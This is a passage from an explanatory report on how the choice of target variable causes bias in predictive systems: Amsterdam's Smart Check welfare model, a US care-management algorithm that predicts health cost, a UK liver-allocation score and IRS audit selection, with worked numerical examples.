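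Lighthouse concluded that reducing bias on one definition "will always result in increased bias according to another definition". This claim goes further than the impossibility theorem, under which an imperfect model cannot equalise all the measures at once when base rates differ. The figures in the table provide a counterexample. Out of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, the original model flagged 346, of whom 209 needed investigating and 137 did not. If it had flagged another 65 who needed investigating, without wrongly flagging anyone else, the share of Dutch flags that are wrong would have fallen to 33.3%, the same as for non-Dutch applicants. The gaps in flag rates and miss rates would have narrowed, and the gaps in the two false positive measures would have stayed the same. A model would need better information about Dutch applicants to do this. Reweighting cannot supply that information,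 so Lighthouse's claim is closer to the truth for reweighting.

### The pilot

By the spring of 2023 the city was confident in Smart Check, which had shown a 20% improvement in accuracy over caseworkers in internal tests. In its *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, the city said that Smart Check treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. It also promised that one enforcement officer would decide whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second would investigate it, and someone from another department would make the final decision.

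The pilot ran for a few months in 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 real applications. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than non-Dutch applicants, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Investigations increased, although the aim had been to reduce them, and the model was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation. Accounts differ on how directly the city could compare the model with caseworkers. Pulitzer Center's article describes a caseworker reviewing each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse reports that the model had fully replaced screening by caseworkers.

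Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later told the council that he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimated it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

### Why the results changed

The threshold probably explains the extra investigations. Lighthouse thought it was too low, because a far larger share of people were worth investigating in the training data than in real life. Suppose half of the training cases were worth investigating and the scores were accurate for the training data. A score of 0.56 then corresponds to odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or 1.27. If only 7% of real applicants are worth investigating, and they otherwise resemble the training cases, the odds must be multiplied by 0.07/0.93, which gives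 about 0.096, or a probability of 9%. To flag only people with at least a 56% chance of needing investigation, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94.

A higher threshold would have cut the number of flags, but Lighthouse found the reversal of the bias harder to explain. The applicants may have changed since 2021–22. The city had chosen its weights to cancel a link between nationality and the label in old investigations. If that link was weaker among 2023 applicants, the same weights would overcorrect and shift mistakes onto Dutch nationals. This does not easily explain the reversal between men and women, because the city had never reweighted by sex. Either the new weights affected women indirectly or something else had changed.

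Chance may also have played a part, since 1,600 applications is a small sample. Suppose half came from men and half from women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, a 22% difference. Even if the model treated the sexes alike, a gap at least this large would occur about 15% of the time. If it had wrongly flagged 160 men and 195 women instead, the ratio would be the same, but chance would produce such a gap less than 4% of the time. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. He and others on the team wanted to keep testing and refining it for perhaps another 12 months.

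A longer pilot would not have fixed the label. City staff decided both which cases in the training data were worth investigating and which of the model's flags were mistakes. If they were quicker to find fault with migrants' applications, they would have counted fewer of the flags on migrants as wrong, and the city's figures would have shown a bias against Dutch nationals, as they did for both the caseworkers and the pilot. An audit that relies on the staff's judgements cannot rule out that they were prejudiced, though the figures don't prove it.

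The city's remedy changed neither the threshold nor the label, so the pilot is weak evidence against reweighting in general. In testing, reweighting had achieved the one result the city wanted from it. The pilot is better evidence that equality achieved on one set of applicants may not hold for the next. It does not show whether a clearer target, such as a specific error in the application, would have worked better, because the city never tried one.

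### Whether the city should have tried

Several people who worked on Smart Check thought the city gave up too easily. Loek Berkers, one of its data scientists, pointed out that stopping the pilot also meant returning to caseworkers, whose bias the city had measured. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, when nobody had systematically tried to correct the staff's bias. The city promised a report on that bias but postponed it several times.

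The city executive had made a similar argument a few weeks before the pilot was cancelled. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), a letter to the local audit office about algorithms in general, it wrote that a well-designed algorithm can be more objective than a caseworker and that human bias is at least as hard to detect. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie*, a draft letter to the council from 2024, lists the safeguards against bias in the manual process. A second person checks every decision, staff can take a course on working without prejudice, and the city does not ask applicants about their religion or origin. These safeguards may prevent some discrimination, but none of them measures how much remains.

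The strongest opposition came from the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that includes welfare recipients and their advocates. City staff first presented the plan to the council in the autumn of 2021. Its members persuaded staff to use fewer inputs and to drop age, but in March 2022 the council still wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". Open Research Amsterdam's *Use cases of citizen participation on AI in Amsterdam*, a page on the city's research site, credits the council with "valuable input" but does not mention that the council rejected the project.

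The council also argued that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Suppose a model catches 80% of fraudulent applications and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 applications, it would correctly flag 24 and wrongly flag 97, so about four in five flags would be wrong. Smart Check also looked for serious errors, which would make its task somewhat easier. Fraud is just as rare when caseworkers do the screening, so the argument counts against suspicion-based screening by anyone. That would not have troubled Anke van der Vliet, a longtime council member, who agreed that the manual process discriminated and said the council had always said so.

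De Koning thought the council would never have approved Smart Check, because there was "too much emotion" in the group and it feared another scandal like the one over childcare benefits. Similar distrust exists outside Amsterdam. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* (2025) describes surveys in which more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain chose between a slow decision on benefits by a human and a faster one by AI with a higher risk of wrongful rejection. Benefit recipients were more sceptical of the AI than other people, and the option of appealing to a human did little to change that. People who didn't receive benefits overestimated how much recipients would trust AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses.

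Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who informally advised the city, objected to the reweighting. He wrote to officials that even if the model treated migrants fairly as a group, it might still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. For example, if a model wrongly flagged 15% of migrant women and 5% of migrant men, and there were equal numbers of each, the rate for all migrants would be an unremarkable 10%. Such biases are hard to find in a small pilot. Five yes-or-no characteristics divide people into 32 groups, which would leave an average of 50 of the pilot's applications in each group.

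De Zwart's deeper objection was to using past behaviour to predict what people will do, which he thought was impossible. This objection only partly applies to Smart Check, because the model was meant to find errors in applications that people had already submitted. He also asked why the city did not instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. If that algorithm wrongly flagged someone, they would receive an unnecessary letter rather than be investigated.

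## Replacing the target variable: health care cost and health need

Amsterdam reweighted its training cases but kept its label. When researchers and the manufacturer tested an American health-care algorithm, they changed only the label, which is the quantity the model predicts, and kept the same patients, inputs and training method.

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the largest commercial algorithms used to pick patients for care-management programmes. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million Americans a year. The programmes give people with complex illnesses extra primary-care appointments and help from dedicated nurses. Places are expensive, so health systems try to offer them to the patients with the greatest need for care.

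### Sicker patients with the same score

The researchers had the records of 43,539 white and 6,079 Black primary-care patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. They also had the algorithm's inputs, scores and objective, which outsiders seldom see when an algorithm is commercial. The algorithm used a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, to predict the patient's total medical spending the following year. It did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for enrolment and asked primary-care doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

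Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26% more than the white patients' 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood-pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. The researchers calculated that the difference in diabetes severity alone implied a 30% difference in death rates.

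Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a list without this gap to estimate how many places Black patients were losing. They swapped a white patient above the threshold with a Black patient below it if the Black patient had more chronic conditions, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally sick. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, the Black share of the list rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

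A real algorithm would probably produce a smaller change. The simulation could only replace white patients with Black ones, so a very sick white patient below the threshold stayed out and a fairly healthy Black patient above it stayed in. It also used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which a real algorithm would have to predict.

The doctors who reviewed the scores corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random among those with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Enrolling the same number of patients with the worst predicted health would have made it 29.2%.

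### Accurate about cost, wrong about need

The algorithm predicted spending almost equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, care in the following year cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But spending understated how ill Black patients were, because their care cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions.

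Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons why even insured patients might get less care. Poorer patients have more trouble arranging transport, childcare and time off work. Black patients may distrust the health system, with some basis in history, and doctors may treat them differently. In one randomised trial, Black patients took up more preventive care when they saw a Black doctor.

A simple model shows what this does to the scores:

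cost = need × access

A patient's need is what all the care they require would cost, and access is the share of that care they receive. Suppose access is 1 in group A and 0.8 in group B, and the model correctly predicts a cost of $10,000 for one patient from each group. Dividing cost by access gives a need of $10,000 for the patient in group A and $12,500 for the patient in group B. If the programme admits everyone with a predicted cost of at least $10,000, it will admit a group A patient with a need of $10,500 but reject a group B patient with a need of $12,000, because that patient's predicted cost is $9,600.

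More records would not close the gap between cost and need. Suppose that group B patients with a need of $12,500 have an average cost of $10,000, with a standard deviation of $5,000. Developers can estimate that average with a standard error of $500 from 100 such patients, or $50 from 10,000. As the sample grows, the estimate gets closer to $10,000, which is $2,500 below the patients' need.

A comparison of average spending would not have exposed the problem either. Black patients at the hospital cost more on average than white patients ($8,442 a year against $7,540) because they were so much sicker, with 1.9 active chronic conditions against 1.2. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions* (2019), an earlier conference abstract by the same team, explains that lower spending on each illness hid most of the difference in health. It places the root cause in the algorithm's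 objective, not in the data or the prediction method. The cost records were accurate, but it was a mistake to treat them as records of health.

### Changing only the target

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models on two thirds of the hospital's data and tested them on the rest. The models differed only in their targets, which were total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

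| Target variable | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the group. The selected patients accounted for 41% more of the chronic illness and 27% less of the spending. The lower share of spending probably shouldn't concern a hospital that runs the programme to save money, because care management works mainly by preventing emergencies and tends to increase spending on primary care and help at home. The model trained on chronic conditions captured almost as much avoidable cost as the one trained on total cost, and the model trained on avoidable cost captured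 the most, so total cost was a questionable target even for a hospital that cared only about savings.

After this analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated part of it on national data covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same risk scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced future cost with an index that combined predictions of health and cost, and left the rest of the system unchanged. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. An article from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business reports a reduction of 86%, but the paper's counts give 84%.

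The result came from predictions on existing records, so it measures how the algorithm would have ranked patients, not the care they received. In 2019 the researchers were working unpaid with the manufacturer on a better health measure, which they hoped to include in a future version of the algorithm. They described the repair as a change to the data, since labels are data, but it is also a redesign because it changes what the system is built to predict.

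### When extra information makes predictions worse

Developers who cannot replace a biased target may be able to limit the damage by giving the model less information. Suppose, in the example with unequal access, that the groups are equal in size and diagnoses reveal need exactly. A model given only diagnoses will estimate cost as 0.9 × need, the average for the two groups. It will predict $10,800 for the group B patient with a need of $12,000 and $9,450 for the group A patient with a need of $10,500. Both cost predictions are wrong, but they rank the patients correctly by need.

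If the developers add past spending as an input, the model can infer each patient's access to care, and its predictions become $9,600 and $10,500. These predictions match the patients' costs exactly but rank the healthier patient first.

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, proved a general version of this result. Compare a model that uses some basic inputs with a fuller model that also uses an extra input. Both predict the proxy as well as their inputs allow, and the researchers measure each model's average squared error against the true quantity. Then

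error of fuller model − error of basic model = *V* − 2*C*

*V* is the extra variation in the proxy that the fuller model explains, and it is never negative. *C* is the average covariance between the fuller model's predictions and the true quantity, among people with the same basic inputs. If *C* is zero or negative, an extra input that changes the predictions makes them worse.

The formula holds for patients with a need of $10,000. The basic model predicts $9,000 for all of them, so each prediction is off by $1,000 and the average squared error is 1,000,000. The fuller model is right about group A and $2,000 too low for group B, so its average squared error is 2,000,000. The two groups' costs are $10,000 and $8,000, which have a variance of 1,000,000. The fuller model explains all of this variance, so *V* is 1,000,000. *C* is zero because all the patients have the same need. The formula therefore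 gives 1,000,000, which is the difference between the two models' average squared errors.

The rule is simpler when the fuller model's prediction changes linearly with the extra input. Developers should then leave the input out if, among people who are otherwise alike, it rises with the proxy but falls with the true quantity, or the reverse. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts arrests as a proxy for crime. Of two people with the same number of past arrests, the one who lives in a more heavily policed neighbourhood has probably committed fewer offences, and so may be less likely to offend again. But the police are more likely to arrest that person again, so a model that uses neighbourhood as an input will give them a higher score.

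The team also tested the idea on a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer's group had released. They trained two models to predict cost, one using 150 inputs and the other using only the 128 that described current health, without past spending or demographics. At every programme size, the 128-input model identified more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and it selected more Black patients.

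The rule is hard to apply because developers usually have no record of the true quantity and have to guess how an input relates to it. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had this problem with 25,918 felony arrests from one American county. They had to simulate who would reoffend, and whether including neighbourhood helped or hurt depended on what they assumed about offending in heavily policed areas.

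Fairness corrections can have the same perverse effect as extra inputs. In *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) used the same synthetic data to train a cost model without race. At the 55th percentile, where doctors start to review patients, white patients cost more than Black patients with the same score. Adding race as an input removed this difference, which an auditor might have counted as a success, but it also widened the gap in chronic conditions.

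### How workplaces settle on a target

Health systems predict cost partly because insurance claims already record it. Passi and Barocas saw convenience similarly influence the choice of target variable at a company they call CarCorp, which sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan. One of them spent six months as a data scientist at the parent company.

CarCorp's managers wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads so that dealers would keep buying them. They decided that a good lead was a person whom a particular dealer would finance. That meant predicting dealers' decisions, but few dealers shared their approval records. Market research suggested that people with a credit score above 500 were much more likely to get a loan, so the team set out to predict whose score was above 500.

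Even credit scores were available for only about a tenth of CarCorp's leads, and only as ranges. Many people fell in the range from 476 to 525, which straddled the cut-off, and for them the models did little better than chance. Free tax statistics did not help. The staff could not tell whether commercial credit data would be useful without buying them, and decided against it. The company halted the project two months later.

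The two targets would have treated borrowers differently. A model of dealers' decisions would have matched most people with the dealer most likely to lend to them, but it would also have copied any prejudice in those decisions. A cut-off at 500 would have excluded everyone below it, including people similar to those dealers had financed before. It might also have introduced dealers to borrowers they had overlooked. Passi and Barocas thought it was far from obvious which target was fairer. Nobody on the project debated the question, and the choice depended on what data the company had and what more data would cost.

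### Learning from patients' pain

Sometimes the convenient label is an expert's opinion. Radiologists grade arthritis of the knee from X-rays on a scale that dates from the 1950s. Black patients and poorer patients tend to report more pain than other patients with the same grade. This may be because something outside the knee, such as stress, makes their pain worse, or because the scale does not measure some of the damage that causes pain.

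Pierson and colleagues tested these explanations by training a neural network to predict, from an X-ray alone, how much pain a patient reported. They trained it on 25,049 observations of 2,877 people and tested it on another 1,295 people, according to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, a philosophical discussion of the study, calls it novel because the researchers built the algorithm specifically to remedy a health disparity.

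The radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the racial difference in pain, and the network's scores accounted for 43%, leaving more than half unexplained. The results were similar for differences by income and education. Since the network used only the X-ray, part of the pain that the grades did not explain probably came from features of the knee that they leave out. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI draws the same conclusion. This interpretation assumes that the network detected damage rather than signs of the patient's demographic characteristics.

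A network trained on radiologists' grades would have learned to miss whatever the radiologists missed, no matter how many X-rays it was trained on. Changing the target was therefore necessary, but the training data also had to include a varied group of patients. When the researchers removed all Black patients from the training data, or all patients with low incomes or less education, the network did worse than networks trained on mixed groups of the same size.

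Surgeons consider the severity of arthritis when deciding who should get a new knee, so better scores could give more Black patients access to surgery. The study measured pain but did not track surgeons' decisions.

### The liver score's five-year horizon

A target can also favour one group because of the period it covers. Since 2018, the United Kingdom has used a Transplant Benefit Score to decide which patient should be offered a liver from a brain-dead donor. According to its page on the *National Liver Offering Scheme*, NHS Blood and Transplant expects the scheme to yield more years of life from transplanted livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list. It defines the score as the difference between a patient's estimated survival with and without a transplant over five years.

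The score counts only survival within the first five years, or 1,826 days. Suppose a 30-year-old would live for 861 days without a transplant and 30 years with one, while a 65-year-old would live for 263 days without a transplant and 12 years with one. The transplant would give the younger patient about 28 extra years and the older patient about 11. The score would count 965 extra days for the younger patient (1,826 − 861) and 1,563 for the older one (1,826 − 263).

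Attia and colleagues modelled scores for 1,808 patients of the Scottish transplant unit, in a study that seven patient organisations cited in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). Median predicted survival without a transplant was 861 days for patients aged 25 to 49 and 263 days for those aged 60 or over. Predicted survival with a transplant was almost the same for both groups, at 1,573 and 1,599 days. The two groups were equally ill on a standard measure of liver disease, but the median score was 706 for the younger group and 1,317 for the older one. The American and continental European schemes that the researchers examined did not favour older patients.

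The five-year limit only partly explains why younger patients waited longer. The score also depends on the prediction that older patients will die much sooner without a transplant, and Attia's team warned that biases in the waiting-list data might make the predictions inaccurate. Whatever the cause, younger patients were waiting an average of 156 days longer than patients over 60, according to agediscrimination.info.

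The scheme's defenders can point out that it did much of what its designers intended. Deaths on the waiting list fell in the first two years, and death rates became similar across age groups. Counting survival over a longer period would move younger patients up the list and delay transplants for some older patients who might die within months. Better survival data can't determine how many of a young person's later years should outweigh an older person's immediate survival.

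NHS Blood and Transplant had launched the score with models built in 2014, and its liver advisory group agreed to update the estimates regularly. It also adjusted the algorithm after monitoring showed an unintended effect on people with liver cancer. The five-year limit stayed in place, and the patient organisations were still challenging it in April 2025. They also asked for quality of life to count, because some people wait for years while too ill to work. In December 2025, Manas announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that a review of the scheme was complete and implementation would follow.

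### When the substitute is biased too

The main objection to replacing a target is that the replacement will have its own biases. A chronic condition enters a patient's record only after a doctor diagnoses it. Black patients in the hospital data made fewer outpatient visits than white patients, 4.31 a year against 4.94, even though they were sicker. The count of chronic conditions may therefore understate their illness, as cost does. Pain reports could also be biased, since people may differ in how they describe the same pain.

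A biased substitute for cost can still be an improvement. Suppose diagnoses capture all of the illness in group A and 95% of it in group B. At equal predictions, group B would then have about 5% more need than group A, compared with 25% more when the target is cost. But if diagnoses captured only 75% of group B's illness, the difference would be 33%, and the new target would be worse than the old one. Developers can't tell these situations apart by comparing cost with diagnoses, because the comparison shows only that the two measures disagree. A data bias profile wouldn't distinguish them either. Mhasawade and colleagues acknowledge that their method for finding a biased proxy requires at least one unbiased proxy, and they assumed that chronic conditions were unbiased.

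Obermeyer and colleagues had stronger grounds for preferring diagnoses to cost, because blood tests and blood-pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. These measurements do not depend on a doctor's willingness to make a diagnosis. However, people who never reach a clinic have no test results. If Black patients are more likely to be missing for that reason, the true difference in health is probably larger than the records suggest, which would strengthen the case against using cost.

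A firmer answer requires new measurements. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend recording the true outcome for a small sample of people. Developers can use this sample to compare models even if it is too small to train one. A health system could fully examine a few hundred randomly chosen members of each group, much as a tax authority can audit random returns to find what its usual selection misses.

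How hard it is to adopt a new target depends on what data an organisation already records. The manufacturer of the care-management algorithm could build its new index from data it already had. For the pain study, patients had to fill in questionnaires. PSC Support and the other charities attribute the liver score's five-year limit to a lack of longer-term data when the scheme began, and more funding could not have produced 20 years of follow-up data in time for the launch.

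## Changing what the system looks for: US tax audits

A system can treat groups unequally even when its target is accurate, if that target covers only part of what matters. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits tax returns to find people who have paid too little. Among low-paid workers, it has looked mainly for people who claimed too much in tax credits, and less for people who hid income. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, found that this priority helps explain why the IRS audits Black taxpayers at several times the rate of others, even though it does not record anyone's race.

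### How a credit claim leads to an audit

The Earned Income Tax Credit tops up the wages of low- and middle-income workers. It is refundable, so if the credit is larger than a worker's tax bill, the IRS pays the worker the difference. About 31 million households receive it, at a cost of $64 billion a year. In 2014, the year most of the study covers, the maximum ranged from $496 for a worker without children to $6,143 for one with three or more. To claim a child, a worker must be related to the child and live with them for more than half the year.

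The IRS picks most of the claims it audits with a program called the Dependent Database. The program flags returns that conflict with outside records, according to GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a review by the US Congress's audit office. These records include a federal registry of child-support and custody orders, and Kidlink, a Social Security file that links children to their parents. A scoring model then ranks the flagged returns, and the IRS audits from the top of the list until it fills its quota. The model used from 2009 to 2024 predicted whether an audit would change the return.

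In 2014 the IRS conducted 94% of its audits of credit claimants by post, and it began two thirds of them before paying the refund. If a taxpayer doesn't reply, the IRS generally disallows the claim. Between 2017 and 2022, roughly a quarter to a third of the audits selected by the program ended this way.

When taxpayers did not reply to an audit, the IRS recorded the case as a change, as it did when it confirmed an error. IRS research found that Black taxpayers were less likely to reply, so the records may contain label bias. However, IRS officials told GAO that counting these cases as errors overstated noncompliance to a similar degree for Black taxpayers and others.

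### Measuring a disparity without records of race

Elzayn's team, which included IRS and Treasury staff, analysed about 148 million returns from 2014 and 780,000 audits. They used each taxpayer's first name, surname and neighbourhood to estimate the probability that the taxpayer was Black. The method multiplies how common each of the three is among Black people, does the same for everyone else, and compares the two products.

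The researchers then used these probabilities to calculate lower and upper estimates of the gap in audit rates. Suppose two neighbourhoods have 1,000 taxpayers each. In the first, the IRS audits 4 of 200 Black taxpayers and 8 of 800 others. In the second, it audits 24 of 800 Black taxpayers and 4 of 200 others. The true audit rates are 2.8% for Black taxpayers and 1.2% for others, a gap of 1.6 percentage points. A researcher who can't see each taxpayer's race knows only that the neighbourhoods are 20% and 80% Black and had 12 and 28 audits.

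For the lower estimate, the researcher counts each person in the first neighbourhood as one-fifth Black and each person in the second as four-fifths Black. This gives audit rates of 2.48% for Black taxpayers and 1.52% for everyone else, a gap of 0.96 percentage points. For the upper estimate, the researcher draws a straight line through the two neighbourhoods' audit rates and extends it to estimate the rates in a neighbourhood with no Black residents and one with only Black residents, which gives a gap of 2.67 points.

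In general, with *D* for the true gap,

lower estimate = *D* − E[Cov(*Y*, *B* | *b*)] / Var(*B*)

upper estimate = *D* + E[Cov(*Y*, *b* | *B*)] / Var(*b*)

where *Y* is 1 if the IRS audits the return, *B* is 1 if the taxpayer is Black, and *b* is the estimated probability of that. The true gap lies between the estimates if both covariances are positive. The first is positive if Black taxpayers face more audits than others with the same estimated probability. The second is positive if, among people of the same race, those with a higher estimated probability face more audits, perhaps because they tend to be poorer. The team checked both conditions against voter records from North Carolina, in which people state their own race. The conditions held for taxpayers as a whole and for credit claimants.

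The IRS audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of others by the lower estimates, and 1.71% and 0.36% by the upper ones. It therefore audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. Part of the reason is that Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit, and the IRS audits claimants more often than others. But the gap was also large among claimants, where Black taxpayers' audit rate was 2.9 to 4.4 times that of others. Among people who did not claim the credit, the gap was only 0.10 to 0.18 percentage points.

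Black claimants tended to underreport more tax than other claimants. But the researchers found that, at every level of underreporting, Black claimants were audited more often than other claimants.

### Three objectives compared

Ordinary audits cover only the returns the IRS selected, so they can't show what a different selection method would have found. But the IRS also audits a random sample of returns almost line by line. Elzayn and colleagues had data from nearly 72,000 of these audits, from 2010 to 2014. They used the credit claimants in this sample to represent all claimants and simulated auditing 1.45% of them, about the actual audit rate.

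The researchers first ranked returns by overclaimed refundable credits, then by total underreported tax from any source. For each objective, they made one list using a model's predictions from information much like the IRS's own, and another using the errors auditors had actually found, to show what perfect predictions would achieve. The audit rates in the table use the lower estimate of the racial gap.

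| Basis for selection | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Underreported tax found per year | Cost of audits per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection, 2014 | 2.99% | 1.04% | | |
| Overclaimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% | $2.3 billion | $13 million |
| Overclaimed credits, perfect knowledge | 2.31% | 1.23% | $4.0 billion | $23 million |
| Total underreported tax, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% | $4.1 billion | $134 million |
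| Total underreported tax, perfect knowledge | 0.74% | 1.63% | $8.9 billion | $99 million |

The list based on predicted credit overclaims closely resembles the IRS's actual choices. Because the IRS keeps the details of its selection process secret, this resemblance is indirect evidence that the objective caused much of the disparity. Government documents also describe the Dependent Database as a tool for finding people who are ineligible for credits.

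Switching to total underreported tax reverses the disparity because the two objectives prioritise different kinds of misreporting. Suppose a worker wrongly claims two children and receives $5,000 too much in credits, while a self-employed builder hides enough income to avoid $15,000 in tax and receive a $3,000 credit he doesn't qualify for. The worker ranks first by overclaimed credits, with $5,000 against $3,000, but the builder ranks first by total underreported tax, with $18,000 against $5,000. Overclaimed credits can't exceed the maximum credit, while hidden income has no such limit.

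When the lists were made with perfect knowledge, 80% of the returns on the credit list had an error about a dependent, compared with 27% on the total-tax list. Business income was underreported on 27% of the returns on the credit list and 86% of those on the total-tax list. The random audits found errors about dependents on about 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of other claimants' returns. One likely reason is that Black parents are less likely to be married, and the rules generally stop people from claiming an unmarried partner's child even if they help support the child. Other claimants were about four times as likely as Black claimants to be among the 1% with the most underreported business income.

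Under the new objective, predicted total underreporting, claimants who are not Black would be audited at 3.8 times the rate of Black claimants. If the IRS instead drew 58% of its audits at random from the predicted total-tax list and 42% from the predicted credit list, both groups would have an audit rate of about 1.45%, ignoring any overlap between the lists. Elzayn and colleagues recommended moving "at least in part" towards total underreporting.

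A third objective is to find as many returns with errors as possible, whatever the size of the error. The researchers trained models to predict whether an error exceeded $100. When the models counted all underreported tax, switching from predicting dollar amounts to predicting errors raised Black claimants' audit rate relative to other claimants', probably because selecting by dollars concentrates audits on the largest sums, which Black claimants were less likely to owe. When the models counted only credits, the switch lowered Black claimants' relative audit rate. The choice between predicting errors and predicting dollars therefore doesn't seem to explain the disparity among claimants.

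### Amounts, presence and cost

The same choice can also shift audits between rich and poor. Suppose people in one group have a 60% chance of owing another $500, and those in a second, richer group have a 30% chance of owing another $40,000. A model that predicts whether a return has an error will favour auditing the first group, while one that predicts the amount owed will favour the second, where the average audit would find $12,000 instead of $300.

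In *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, Emily Black and colleagues (2022) examined how the design of audit models affects people with different incomes. Vertical equity means properly accounting for relevant differences between people, such as their ability to pay. Using IRS data from 2010 to 2014, they found that more flexible classifiers, which predict a category such as "has an error", shifted audits from high-income to middle-income taxpayers. They also warned that a narrow focus on return on investment can undermine vertical equity.

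The simulated audits of credit claimants help explain that warning. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that an audit costs the IRS about $370 if the claimant has a substantial business and $23 otherwise. Only 3% of returns on the predicted credit list had substantial business income, compared with 93% on the predicted total-tax list. Switching from the first list to the second would therefore raise the average cost per audit from about $33 to $344.

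Auditing the credit list finds roughly $180 of underreported tax for every dollar spent, and auditing the total-tax list finds roughly $30, so an agency that wanted the highest return per dollar would keep auditing credit claims. But auditing the total-tax list finds $1.8 billion more for an extra $121 million, or about $15 per extra dollar. With a less favourable measure of costs, based on the thorough random audits, this falls to about $6.

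These sums are what auditors would assess, before any reductions from appeals or unpaid bills. Collecting hidden tax from a business may also be harder than withholding a refund. Without a larger budget, the IRS would have to audit far fewer claimants. The researchers thought the agency might eventually cut costs by checking more business deductions by post.

### What better records could repair

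If the IRS continued to focus on credits, better predictions could remove at most about 45% of the gap in audit rates between Black and other claimants. With perfect knowledge of who had overclaimed, the gap would be 1.08 percentage points instead of 1.95. Black claimants would still face audits at nearly twice the rate of others, because they make more of the errors that the IRS has chosen to pursue.

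The IRS's own warning signal for ineligible children wrongly marked about 5% of Black claimants with eligible children as high-risk, compared with 3% of other claimants with eligible children. Missing birth records are a likely cause of the difference. Among children claimed for the credit, the father's Social Security number was missing for 54% of those claimed by Black taxpayers and 37% of those claimed by others. The mother's number was missing about equally often, for 15% and 16%. It is harder to verify that a man is a child's father when his number is missing, and the racial gap in audit rates was especially large among unmarried men who claimed dependents.

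The IRS has tried to fill in these records with help from the Social Security Administration. According to the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration's report *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), this considerably reduced missing values, particularly for mothers. Fathers' numbers were still missing more often than mothers', and more often for Black and Hispanic fathers than for white fathers.

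Some of the faults were in the model. GAO found that a return could get a lower risk score than another even though it broke all the same rules and more. This would happen if the score were an average, since a return that broke one rule worth 0.9 would score 0.9, but one that also broke a rule worth 0.5 would score 0.7. Some risk scores in the program also differed by sex, and the IRS had not updated them since 2001.

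Removing information can also reduce the disparity. Elzayn and colleagues tested this on their own credit model by dropping six important inputs that were strongly related to race. The model performed about as well at the actual audit rate, with a much smaller disparity. They did not claim that the IRS could achieve the same result by dropping those inputs, because its model is different.

### The IRS's redesign

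An early version of the study appeared in January 2023. In May, IRS Commissioner Danny Werfel acknowledged racial disparities in how the agency selected tax credit claims for audit, and in September he promised Congress that the agency would make changes.

The IRS made the first change in 2024, when it introduced a new scoring model that kept the Dependent Database but largely replaced the old method of ranking returns. In a pilot, the new model selected mostly different returns from the old method, and a smaller share of its audits ended without a change. But GAO pointed out that many of these audits ended because taxpayers had not responded adequately, which may partly explain the apparent improvement.

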